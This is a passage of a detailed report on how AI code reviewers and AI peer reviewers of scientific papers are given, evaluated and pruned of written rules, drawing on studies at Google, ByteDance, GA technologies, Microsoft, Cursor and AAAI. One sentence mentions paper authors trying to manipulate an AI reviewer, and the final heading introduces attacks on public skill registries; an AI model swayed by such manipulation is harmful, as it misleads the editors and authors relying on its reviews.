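Google's AutoCommenter is an early example. Google's human reviewers often end a comment with a link to the relevant page of the company's coding guidelines. Google trained a model on about 800,000 examples of code with such comments, so that it could pick out a line in a file and attach the right link. The model's rules were therefore stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than in a document people could read.

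About 3,000 volunteers started using Google's AI code reviewer in July 2022, and within days they had filed many complaints, a large share of them about one guideline on Python imports, according to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024). Google had changed the guideline earlier that year, but the model's training data included comments from before the change. Correcting the model would have required cleaning the data and retraining, so the team instead added a filter that hid the model's outdated comments, which they could do immediately.

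Other guidelines were current but still produced comments that many developers didn't find useful. After several months, only 54% of the comments that received feedback got a positive response. Fifteen developers from other teams then rated about 370 comments, and their ratings showed clear patterns. One guideline, for example, led AutoCommenter to point out missing full stops in code comments, which was correct but hardly worth the effort of fixing. Hiding 17 guidelines would have raised the positive share from 54% to 66% on the same feedback. The team hid those and five more, rewrote the summaries of the most common guidelines, and reached its target of 80% positive feedback.

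In July 2023, Google turned on its AI code reviewer, AutoCommenter, for a random half of its developers. Developers seemed to like its comments, but Google found no significant change in how long reviews took, how much time developers spent on them or how many rounds they needed. Coding became slightly faster.

### How ByteDance decides which rules to drop

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, gave its reviewer an explicit list of rules. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BITSAI-CR*, describe a system with 219 rules for five programming languages. Some came from automatic checks that developers usually accepted, and others from recurring kinds of comment by human reviewers. The system, BitsAI-CR, works in four steps:

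1. A program splits the proposed change into pieces and adds the surrounding code.
2. RuleChecker, a model trained on examples of the rules, proposes comments.
3. ReviewFilter, another trained model, decides whether to keep each comment.
4. A program removes comments that are nearly the same.

ByteDance added ReviewFilter because RuleChecker reported problems that didn't exist. One comment recommended deleting the underscore from `basicInfoInstantHome`, which has no underscore, and further training didn't eliminate such errors. On 1,397 test cases, ReviewFilter raised precision (the share of comments that were correct) from 57% to 66%. It also removed some good comments, so the share of known faults that the system found fell from 45.5% to 39.8%. Sun and colleagues accepted this because developers who get many comments tend to ignore them all, much as doctors do with alerts. In daily use,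 weekly precision peaked at 75%, but this is a 2025 result from a model that newer ones have since surpassed.

Higher precision didn't make every comment worth reading. In a survey of 137 users, 17 complained about correct but unnecessary comments and 15 about incorrect ones. ByteDance therefore also measured whether developers did anything about a comment:

> Outdated Rate = (comments seen whose flagged lines later changed ÷ all comments seen) × 100%

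If developers see 200 comments in a week and later edit lines flagged by 50 of those comments, the rate is 25%. A comment counts if developers change any one of the lines it flagged.

The team judges each rule over 14 days against an Outdated Rate of about 25% and a precision of about 65%, each plus or minus five points. If a rule has low precision, the team uses examples from it for retraining. If precision is high but the Outdated Rate stays low, the rule is correct but developers are ignoring it, so the team considers removing the rule.

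The Outdated Rate for Go code, one of ByteDance's main languages, stayed near 15% for ten weeks while precision improved. It rose to about 20% after the list of Go rules grew to 73. The team began removing weak rules in week 14, and the rate was 26.7% by week 18. The rate for comments by ByteDance's human reviewers varies between 35% and 46%. EasyList never had a numerical test like this for removing rules. ByteDance's results suggest that such a test can help, although the team was also retraining its models during those weeks.

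However, a strict cut-off would be risky. Developers changed the flagged lines after 31.5% of comments about spelling errors but only 11.5% of comments about SQL injection, a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on a database. On these figures alone, ByteDance would keep checking for spelling errors but stop checking for SQL injection. The SQL injection figure probably rests on very few cases, since the flaw accounted for only 0.08% of comments, and three changes in 26 comments would give 11.5%.

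### Why a changed line is weak evidence

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that developers may change a flagged line for reasons unrelated to the comment. Developers may also change the line without fixing the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3.

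1. The developer reformats the line. It has changed, but the function still accepts −3.
2. The developer adds a check for negative numbers. The reviewer's example now works, but the function accepts zero.
3. The developer moves the check into a separate helper function and corrects it. The problem is gone.
4. Someone later edits the helper, and the function accepts zero again. The lines that the reviewer flagged haven't changed this time.

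The Outdated Rate would count a success at the first step and never reverse it. Alenezi built 441 artificial histories of this kind from small Python programs and tested a simple rule that marks a comment as resolved once its line has changed. Of the versions that still had the fault, the rule marked 72.9% as resolved. That percentage depends on how many cosmetic edits and partial repairs Alenezi included, so it doesn't estimate the error at ByteDance or anywhere else.

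Google's team checked a similar measure by hand. In half of 6,000 cases, AutoCommenter no longer made its comment on the final version of the code. The team inspected 40 of these and found that the developer had fixed the problem in 80%, which puts the rate of actual fixes at about 40% of all cases. ByteDance could correct its figure the same way. Its 26.7% also includes some edits that would have happened anyway, so it would help to know how often its developers edit lines that nobody flagged.

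### Kleene: from a comment to a rule

GA technologies, a Japanese property technology company, runs an AI code reviewer called Kleene, which developers can use on their own changes before they open a pull request. Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, who built and operate Kleene, followed its rules from the original human review comments to what developers did months later (*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, 2026).

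Kleene's rules start as review threads, each consisting of a reviewer's comment on some lines of code and any replies. Language models do all the work up to the last step:

1. They discard threads that contain no valuable point or none that applies beyond the original change.
2. The reproduction test checks whether a model needs the rule. The program restores the code that the human reviewer saw and hides the comment. A model reviews the change up to three times, and another model judges whether any of its comments makes the human's point. If one does, the pipeline drops the thread.
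3. If none does, a model drafts a rule from the thread. It merges drafts that make the same point and drops any that an existing rule covers.
4. Kleene tries out the draft on the original change and on an invented example. If it misses the problem in the original, a model makes the rule more specific. If it misses the invented one, a model makes the rule more general. This continues until the draft passes both.
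5. The rule goes into the rules folder of the repository it came from.

The reproduction test is a sensible way to limit the number of rules, since each one needs upkeep and competes for the reviewer's attention. But its result applies only to the model tested. A newer model might make the same comment without the rule, which would then be unnecessary.

The trials in step 4 have a more serious gap, because they include no negative cases (examples on which the rule should produce no report). A rule that made Kleene report a problem in every change could pass both trials.

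When a developer asks for a review, one of Kleene's agents reads a short description of when each rule applies and opens the rules that seem relevant. If it bases a comment on a rule, it names the rule. Asada and colleagues call this an attribution. The agent must then consider whether the issue could cause real trouble, whether it affects other people's code and whether the grounds for the comment would persuade the developer. If any answer is no, it withholds the comment.

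### What happened to the rules

The table follows the rules from the original threads to recorded changes in the code.

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Human review threads collected | 3,579 threads |
| Passed both rounds of screening | 961 threads |
| Went through the reproduction test | 974 threads |
| The model never made the human's point | 627 threads |
| Rules ever deployed | 544 rules |
| Had a chance to run during the study | 464 rules |
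| Named in at least one proposed comment | 259 rules |
| Had at least one comment shown to a developer | 195 rules |
| Had at least one shown comment followed by a recorded code change | 94 rules |

(More threads went through the reproduction test than passed screening because the early records are incomplete and the pipeline didn't always keep to its order.)

The last four rows cover 942 review sessions from 46 accounts over 65 days, from July to September 2026. All the data come from one company, whose developers chose whether to use Kleene, so those who disliked it probably contributed little data.

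About a fifth of the 464 rules led to a recorded code change, but the rest weren't necessarily useless. Kleene never named 205 of them, and the logs don't show why. Perhaps no change called for the rule, the agent never opened it, or the agent opened it and correctly made no comment. Hospital staff faced the same ambiguity when an alert stopped firing. Some rules would also go unnamed by chance. If Kleene had spread its comments at random over each repository's rules, about 130 rules would still have had none.

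The count of 94 successes may be too high. It rests on 190 comments that were followed by a code change. For 58 of these comments, another of Kleene's agents had commented on the same line, so the developer may have been responding to that agent instead. Of the 190 comments, 51 came from sessions outside the interactive mode, almost all in an automatic mode in which Kleene edits the code itself.

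Asada and colleagues also tested whether a team could have picked the useful rules in advance. They ranked the rules in each repository by features such as length and whether the text included an example. The top half contained 105 of the 195 rules (53.8%) that later led to a comment shown to a developer. A random half would have contained 49.2%, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

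The number of sessions in which a rule could run looked like a much better predictor only when the researchers pooled all the repositories. Within a repository, it predicted no better than chance. All 33 rules in one repository had 77 sessions, while all 29 in another had five, so the number mostly identified the busy repositories. A company that ranks its rules by raw use would make the same mistake and keep the rules of the teams that run the most reviews.

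### What the model added

One reviewer at GA technologies asked a colleague to set a minimum and maximum for the number of IDs in a request. The rule drawn from this thread kept the instruction and added the reason that, without an upper limit, the work of handling a request grows with the number of items and can overwhelm the system. Two months later, Kleene cited the rule when it objected to code that sent an error notification for every record in a loop. According to the records, the code was then changed. The objection may well have been good, but the human reviewer had asked only for limits on the number of IDs in a request.

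This was typical of the 12 rules that Asada and colleagues traced in detail. Later comments gave 56 different clauses from these rules as their reasons:

- 2 were explicit in the original thread.
- 38 added conditions or steps to something in the thread.
- 16 had no counterpart in the thread that the researchers could find.

The researchers chose rules that had produced both shown and withheld comments, so the proportions may differ for other rules. A model did the classification, and one of the researchers checked it, agreeing on 11 of the 12 rules.

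The additions aren't necessarily faults. If Compton and Jansen were right that experts justify a conclusion to suit the occasion, someone always has to supply the general rule, and here a model supplied it. But a maintainer who finds an exception written into one of these rules can't assume that any engineer at the company agreed to that exception.

An attribution doesn't mean that Kleene's comment requested a change, so a count of attributions gives a comment that requests nothing the same weight as one that prevents an outage. Besides the comments they had used to select the 12 rules, the researchers read 79 others that named any of those rules. Of these, 45 requested nothing, including 27 that stated that the rule applied. For instance, one rule called for merging duplicated code. Kleene's comment on one change stated that this rule applied but requested nothing, because the developers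 had already left a note and opened an issue about the duplication.

### Would the original comment have worked as well?

A rule might help only because of the human comment behind it, and rewriting that comment as a rule might add nothing. To test this, Asada and colleagues built 20 code changes around five rules. Ten changes contained a problem that the reviewer should report. In another five, the rule's conditions didn't hold, and in the last five, an exception written in the rule applied. A model reviewed each change once with no added knowledge, once with the unedited comment thread and once with the finished rule.

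| Given to the model | Problems fully reported | Unwanted requests when the rule's conditions didn't hold | Unwanted requests when an exception applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Unedited thread | 8 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Finished rule | 10 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Giving the model only the thread worked surprisingly well. In one thread, a reviewer had written a single sentence asking a colleague to spell out "opportunity" instead of abbreviating it. Given only this thread, the model objected to the names `bk` and `phone_num` in new code, which it had not done without the thread.

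The finished rule's lead of two cases could be chance, since the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0 to 40 percentage points. In both cases, the model with the thread described the underlying problem but left out a required detail. The design also favoured the rules somewhat, because the researchers wrote the cases and the scoring criteria with the rules in mind.

If rewriting helps, the most interesting evidence is in the last column. A thread records what one reviewer wanted on one occasion and seldom covers when the advice doesn't apply. A rule can include those exceptions, and the model made fewer unwanted requests when the rule included them. Five cases are only enough for a hint, but the lack of negative cases in Kleene's own trials now seems like a missed opportunity.

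Rules also have a practical advantage that the experiment did not test. The researchers gave the model the right thread each time, but in daily use it would have to find that thread among thousands.

### One rule for every accepted comment

In *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026) describe a simpler design that they used at Microsoft. Whenever an engineer accepts a review comment about a mistake that could plausibly happen again elsewhere, someone adds a rule to a shared instruction file. The file also contains a checklist that the team's AI agents go through before submitting code. The team sometimes refines rules but rarely removes them.

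Many of these rules come from mistakes an agent has made, which is a rough substitute for Kleene's reproduction test. But one failure is weaker evidence than three, because the agent might have got the same thing right on another attempt.

The file grew from 5 behavioural rules to 18 in four weeks, along with at least 15 coding standards. Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of mistake and report no repeats in 74 "exposures". But the exposures seem to be the sessions that remained after each rule was added. A rule added in the first of the 11 sessions has ten exposures, and one added in the second has nine. Some of those sessions were reviews or investigations of incidents, in which the agent may have had no chance to make the mistake. The study also had no comparison group without the rules, as the authors acknowledge.

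Even this short list contained a contradiction. One rule required the agent to dispose of every object of a certain kind after use, and another forbade it to dispose of a particular object of that kind. The team noticed the conflict in a code review and narrowed the broader rule, much as an expert might add an exception to a ripple-down rule.

Aggarwal and Ghalaty rely on such reviews to keep the file sound, since every change to it goes through a pull request. But in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) found that elsewhere, 71.9% of 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files got no substantive review of those changes. The automatic checks on the Microsoft file verify that it has the required sections, so they wouldn't catch a rule that has become false. The shared and personal rules together came to about 4,800 words, which a model could still easily read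 at once, so never deleting anything had not yet caused problems.

### What would show that a rule is worth keeping?

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, lets its reviewer, Bugbot, decide which rules to use. Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that Bugbot drafts rules from developers' reactions and replies and from human reviewers' comments. It activates a rule once enough signals support it and disables the rule if they turn negative. By the April 2026 announcement, more than 110,000 repositories had enabled this feature and Bugbot had generated over 44,000 rules, so most of these repositories had none. Zhao also reports that developers were fixing 78% of the bugs Bugbot pointed out, up from 52% in July 2025. He credits the improvement to earlier offline experiments, so it isn't evidence that the learned rules help.

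Automatic upkeep can also leave a team with rules it doesn't control. In a request on Cursor's forum, *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a user complains that the learned rules exist only in Cursor's dashboard. The team's own rules are in its repository, where colleagues review each change, and the two sets can conflict.

Qodo counts how often a team merges code while a violation of a rule is still open. This is a useful warning sign, but Qodo gives three possible explanations for it. The team may no longer agree with the rule, it may agree but have no time to comply, or the rule may be flagging code it shouldn't. The right response is to delete the rule in the first case, make time in the second and narrow the rule in the third, but the count doesn't show which case applies.

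All of these signals also work badly for rare problems. Suppose a rule catches a serious fault that appears in one of every 200 reviews. The median rule at GA technologies had 27 sessions in which it could run. The chance that the fault would appear at least once in 27 sessions is 1 − (199/200)²⁷, or about 13%. Roughly seven in eight such rules would look unused after 65 days, although each might be more useful than a hundred comments about spelling.

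Running the reviewer on the same changes with and without the rule would give more direct evidence. The rule helps if it lets the reviewer catch a fault it would otherwise miss, and does harm if it leads to complaints about code that is fine. Asada and colleagues suggest a similar comparison with the original thread, though they haven't tried it as a way of deciding which rules to keep. Rather than wait for a rare fault to occur, a team could plant one in a copy of the code, add a few harmless changes that look similar, and repeat the test whenever the model or the rule changes.

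## Guidelines and community skills for AI review of scientific papers

Software companies had to extract review rules from old comments, but scientific conferences already had written guidelines for human reviewers. The number of submissions also gives conferences a pressing reason to try AI. AAAI, one of the largest AI research conferences, received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and needed a committee of over 28,000 people.

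AAAI responded with the first conference-wide trial of AI reviews on live submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. Generating them all took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits.

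### The AAAI-26 pilot

The organisers found, as others had, that simply asking a model to review a paper produces poor reviews. They therefore wrote separate instructions for each part of the job, and each stage built on the results of the earlier ones:

1. Story: how the paper frames its problem and its claims.
2. Presentation: whether the paper is clear.
3. Evaluations: whether the experiments are sufficient. The model could run code to check.
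4. Correctness: whether the mathematics and algorithms are right, again with code.
5. Significance: how the work compares with earlier research, with a web search.
6. The model compiled a review, criticised its own draft for unsupported claims and revised it.

To test the system, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 faults in papers from the previous year's conference. They compared the full system with a model given a single review prompt.

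| Kind of fault | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The full system did better on every kind of fault, though the test doesn't separate the effect of the instructions from the effects of the extra computation and self-critique. Significance was the hardest category. The stage devoted to it found 53% of those faults, but the model must have dropped some of them when it compiled the final review. Like Kleene's trials at GA Technologies, the test didn't count false alarms. It counted only the planted faults that the system found, so a reviewer that complained about everything would have scored well.

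Biswas and colleagues also surveyed authors and committee members, who rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. They received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. The AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). They scored worse for dwelling on minor issues (0.38), making technical errors of their own (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Responding was voluntary, and authors may find it easier to like a review that doesn't score their paper.

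The most frequent complaint in the written comments was poor judgement of a paper's novelty, significance and impact. Other common complaints were nitpicking, excessive length, misreadings and shallow knowledge of the field. Length is easy to fix with a rule, such as the cap on nits in Anthropic's sample REVIEW.md. Significance is harder to fix this way, because it already had its own stage, instructions and web search.

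Committee members also disagreed about what the AI reviews added. About 47% said the AI had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

### What 45 scientists thought of individual criticisms

A survey can show that people liked a review without showing that its criticisms were right. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, therefore recruited 45 scientists to judge criticisms one at a time. The scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, each working on papers from their own subfield. For each criticism, they answered up to three questions:

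1. Is it correct, meaning that the problem really exists in the paper?
2. If so, is it significant, marginal or not worth including?
3. If it is at least marginal, does the reviewer give enough evidence for it?

The human criticisms came from the journals' published review files. The AI reviewers, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, received the manuscript as it stood before the human review, along with any supplementary files and code.

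On a measure that combined all three questions, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models were statistically indistinguishable from the best-rated humans. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than those humans did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised a point that no human reviewer had raised.

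The study's design probably helped the models. Kim and colleagues told them to make at most five criticisms each, while the human reviewers averaged almost nine, and one made 72. A reviewer limited to five can leave out doubtful or trivial ones. All 82 papers were also eventually published, so the study can't show whether an AI reviewer would recognise a paper that a journal should reject.

Two AI models reviewing the same paper also shared 21% of their criticisms, compared with only 3% for two human reviewers. A panel of AI reviewers would therefore offer less variety than its size suggests. If many journals gave their AI reviewers the same rule file, the reviews might become even more alike.

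Kim and colleagues used the scientists' comments to identify 16 recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers didn't share. Three of them accounted for most of the incorrect criticisms: limited knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of content across long papers and their supplementary files, and treating minor issues as serious. Written rules might well help with a subfield's conventions, since a specialist can write those down, but they can't do much about a model that loses track of a long file.

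### An experiment with reviewer guidelines

Conference guidelines are an obvious place to look for good rules, because research communities have revised them over many years of use. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, tested whether they bring a model's scores closer to those of human reviewers. They took 1,500 random submissions to the 2024 meeting of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and had three models rate each one from 1 to 10. They measured the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

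> RMSE = √(average of (model's score − average human score)²)

A model that is always three points off has an RMSE of 3, and lower is better. The researchers tried five kinds of guidance:

- No guideline, only an instruction to act as an expert reviewer.
- The official guidelines of ICLR, of NeurIPS (another large machine learning conference) or of ARR (a reviewing system for research on language technology).
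- The same guidelines after ChatGPT had reworded them as short instructions and left out the administrative notes.
- Checklists that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, distilled from 30 human reviews. The researchers made separate ones from "good" and "bad" reviews, which they sorted by length, timing, use of references and consistency.
- The same checklists with a strict point system.

| Guidance | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
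|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| NeurIPS, official text | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 |
| ICLR, official text | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.89 |
| ARR, official text | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.32 |
| NeurIPS, reworded | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.32 |
| ICLR, reworded | 2.99 | 3.05 | 3.09 |
| ARR, reworded | 2.97 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| Checklist from good reviews | 3.22 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
| Checklist from bad reviews | 3.14 | 3.06 | 3.69 |
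| Checklist from good reviews, with points | 4.42 | 4.26 | 4.57 |

The official text reduced the error in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, Qwen3-30B did slightly worse with the ARR text than with no guideline. The wording mattered as much as the choice of conference. The official NeurIPS text gave the lowest error for all three models, but it lost that lead completely after ChatGPT reworded it. A community that tidies up its rules for a model could therefore change their effect by accident.

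The checklists distilled from human reviews did less well than the NeurIPS and ICLR texts, though DeepSeek's error was lower with either checklist than with the official ARR text. It hardly mattered whether the checklist came from good or bad reviews, and for two of the three models the bad reviews gave slightly better results. The reason may be that the questions are too general. A typical one is "Is the contribution incremental or a re-implementation of existing ideas?" Any reviewer already knows to ask this, and the difficulty is in telling whether the answer is yes. Gemini had to generalise from 30 reviews of different papers, so the checklists lost what each reviewer knew about their particular paper. Many of these questions would probably have failed Kleene's reproduction test, because a model could raise them without help.

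### What went wrong with the points

Under the point system, the model answered 20 yes-or-no questions, ten about merits and ten about faults. It added a point for each merit, subtracted one for each fault and converted the total to a score:

> score = (total + 10) ÷ 20 × 9 + 1, rounded to a whole number

A paper with eight of the merits and two of the faults has a total of 6 and a score of 8.2, which rounds to 8, or "accept". But one of the two faults might be that the results don't support the paper's main claim. A human reviewer would probably reject such a paper however well written it was, while the point system lets a few minor merits make up for the problem.

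The questions also overlap. Clear writing counts as a merit and poor writing as a fault, so the same quality can affect the total twice, much as two SpamAssassin rules both penalised a wrong date. The prompt also contained a small contradiction. Its formula gives 5.5 for a total of 0, which rounds to 6, but the prompt listed the result as 5.

Adding up the points increased the error for each of the three models by more than one point on the ten-point scale. The same questions did much less harm when the model could weigh the answers itself, so this result is stronger evidence against adding up points than against using checklists.

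### Why agreement with human scores is a weak measure

A reviewer can have a low RMSE without having good judgement. Suppose human reviewers give three papers average scores of 3, 5 and 7.

| AI reviewer | Its scores | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Generous, but ranks the papers correctly | 6, 8, 10 | 3.0 |
| Gives every paper the same score | 5, 5, 5 | 1.6 |

The second reviewer looks much better, although it could have produced its scores without opening the papers.

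Real models do tend to give high scores. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three models review 50 submissions to ICLR 2026, with the conference's reviewing guidelines in the prompt. The average score was 4.3 from human reviewers, 6.8 from GPT-5, and 7.9 from both Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL. GPT-5's scores correlated fairly well with the human scores (0.62), but the other two models' scores had almost no relation to them. Llama's average was 8.00 for accepted papers and 8.03 for rejected ones.

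Fichtl and colleagues' figures for accepted and rejected papers imply that giving all 50 papers a 4.3 would have produced an RMSE of about 1.25. The lowest RMSE in the guideline experiment was 2.07. The two studies used papers from different years, and choosing that score would require knowing the average in advance. Even so, probably none of the guidelines made the models as accurate as a well-chosen constant score.

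A guideline can therefore reduce the error just by making a generous model stricter. One review that Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada reproduce suggests how this might happen. With the official NeurIPS text in its prompt, Qwen3-30B listed five weaknesses in a paper, including missing code, missing error bars and no discussion of harm to society. Each cited a numbered question from a checklist, but the paper was an ICLR submission and had no reason to follow another conference's checklist. The reworded NeurIPS text doesn't contain these numbered questions, which might help explain why it lost its advantage. A single review can't establish this for 1,500 papers, though the problem is familiar from hospitals, where rules written for one institution could run at another and still fit poorly.

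Human scores are also an unreliable standard. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. Kim and colleagues recount that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. Even when two reviewers agree on a score, their reasons may be unrelated. A human might give a paper a 4 because its control group is badly chosen, while a model might give it a 4 because the code is missing. An author who received only the model's review would add the code without learning that the control group needed fixing.

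### Rubrics for the text of a review

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *REVIEWGROUNDER*, concentrated on what a review contains. Their system, ReviewGrounder, works in three stages:

1. A small model trained on ICLR reviews writes a draft.
2. One agent searches for related papers, another examines the method and the claimed contribution, and a third examines the results.
3. A larger model rewrites the draft using these findings and eight general rubrics, for example that a criticism should rest on evidence from the paper.

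The developers then graded the reviews with separate rubrics, which a model had written for each paper from its text and its human reviews. A rubric might require the review to mention a particular comparison missing from the paper. ReviewGrounder had no access to these paper-specific rubrics while writing its reviews, since they would have revealed what the reviews were expected to say.

On about 1,300 ICLR papers, ReviewGrounder scored 10.8 out of 14, compared with 7.9 for the best competing system. The largest gain was in backing up criticisms with evidence, where it scored 1.48 out of 2 and no competitor scored above 0.36. Nearly all the systems got close to full marks for polite tone.

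The comparison favoured ReviewGrounder in two ways. GPT-OSS-120B wrote both the paper-specific rubrics and the final version of ReviewGrounder's reviews, and it also did the grading. ReviewGrounder also had the general rubrics on which the paper-specific ones were based, while its competitors had only the paper. Human experts who rated reviews of 120 papers agreed closely with the automatic grades, but they rated only ReviewGrounder's reviews, so their ratings can't confirm that it beat its competitors.

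ReviewGrounder also removed the three agents one at a time. Removing the agent that examines results lowered the score most, to 10.0. The comparison did not include removing the general rubrics, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from written rules and how much from checking the paper carefully.

The general rubrics describe how to support a criticism and let the model judge its importance, whereas the point system fixed the importance of every answer in advance. On the evidence so far, rules like the general rubrics look more promising for reviewing papers. Authors may also try to manipulate an AI reviewer, and such attempts lowered ReviewGrounder's score less than a competing system's.

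### Skills that researchers share

Researchers have started to share review instructions as skills. K-Dense, an AI company, publishes a skill for peer review. In June 2026, Turner called on research communities to write skills for their own fields.

Kim and colleagues found that unfamiliarity with a subfield was a major source of incorrect criticisms, which gives some support to writing skills for each field. An astronomer, for instance, could write a rule against demanding a repeat observation of a supernova. A general checklist is unlikely to include such a rule, and a model that has learned to favor replication might well make the demand.

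The difficulty is finding enough people to maintain such rules. The researchers needed 45 scientists to judge the study's 82 papers, which fell into 27 subject categories. A library with similar coverage would need someone in each field who notices when methods change. A statistician who maintains a general file is unlikely to know when a new telescope makes an astronomy rule out of date.

Existing tests of open reviewing tools don't isolate the effect of the written instructions. Kim and colleagues report that 95.5% of the criticisms from their own open-source tool, CMU Paper Reviewer, were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 59.8% for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and 57.6% for OpenAIReview. In the main study, the best AI reviewer scored only 60.0% based on scientists' ratings, so the 95.5% and 60.0% figures probably rest on different standards.

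Skills could be tested in the same way as code review rules, by comparing reviews done with and without them. Some of the test cases could use the faults AAAI planted. Specialists would have to write or choose the negative cases, such as a sound paper that uses an unusual design for a good reason, because recognising that the design is sound requires knowledge of the field.

Many reviewers can't use a skill. In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues collected the AI policies for reviewers at 63 leading AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals.

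| Policy | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers may not use AI | 13 | 28 |
| Some uses allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| The venue runs its own AI reviews | 1 | 1 |

Of the 18 medical journals that allow some uses of AI, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. Reviewers for these journals would therefore have few permitted uses for a skill that checks clinical trials for unplanned subgroup results. Authors could run it on their own drafts before submission, but then most reports of false alarms would come from authors, who have an interest in looser rules, like the companies that ask EasyList for exceptions.

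### Judging research proposals

A reviewer of a finished paper can look for faults that are already there. Someone who judges a proposal has to predict which project will be worth doing, and it is less clear that written rules can help with this. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested models on proposals for AI safety research, which aims to understand and prevent harm from AI systems. They built the test as follows:

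1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions.
2. Four researchers, from a group of ten, scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5. All of them used the same written rubric.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

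A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would have made the same choice about 77% of the time.

Before the discussions, the experts agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time, close to chance, even though they shared a rubric. Agreement reached 68% for judgements that a researcher had made with strong confidence after discussion. According to the transcripts, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. A more detailed rubric might resolve disagreements about weights, but not about whether an untried technique will work.

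The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60% of the time, and most of the others did no better than chance. Baig and colleagues also found that the rubric raised Fable 5's accuracy from 46% to 60% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 40% to 55%, while three other models gained five points or less. With only 92 pairs, each of these figures could be off by about ten points. The rubric probably helps, but even the best model remains well below the researchers' accuracy.

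One rule in the rubric was that readers should not focus on how well a proposal answered the original question. The models were given this rule, but when both proposals addressed the same question, their explanations still relied on that criterion 42% of the time. Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions right, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 pairs with the same question right. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. That is only about three pairs, but it suggests that withholding information may be safer than telling a reviewer to ignore it.

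Adding examples of the researchers' preferences to the prompt helped some models and hurt others. The models' explanations showed that they often learned shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A rule library that collects past decisions without the reasons for them could lead models to learn similar shortcuts.

A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals across five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. More time might raise the researchers' agreement as well as the models' accuracy. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when allowed to reason longer.

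Models may also be able to learn some research judgement without written rules. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on citations to predict which research would have more impact. It also worked on later papers and on fields outside its training data, and it kept its advantage when the researchers compared papers on similar topics from similar institutions.

Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, though, and a flawed paper on a popular subject can get plenty. Training also stores the judgement in the model's weights, where no community can read or edit it. Google had this problem with AutoCommenter's outdated advice on Python imports, but its engineers could compare that advice with the current guideline. If a model learned to undervalue a neglected field, a specialist in that field would have no written rule to correct.

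## Public skill registries and how their contents are copied, aged and attacked

Anyone who writes a review skill for their own field can publish it for others to install. The web company Vercel runs the registry skills.sh, which lists 1,522,971 skills, according to Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory*. One skill, "code-review", has 601,100 installs.

EasyList is used on even more devices, but ad blockers update it every day or every few days, so a correction soon reaches nearly everyone. People, by contrast, often install a skill once and never update it.

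### From an author's folder to another team's project

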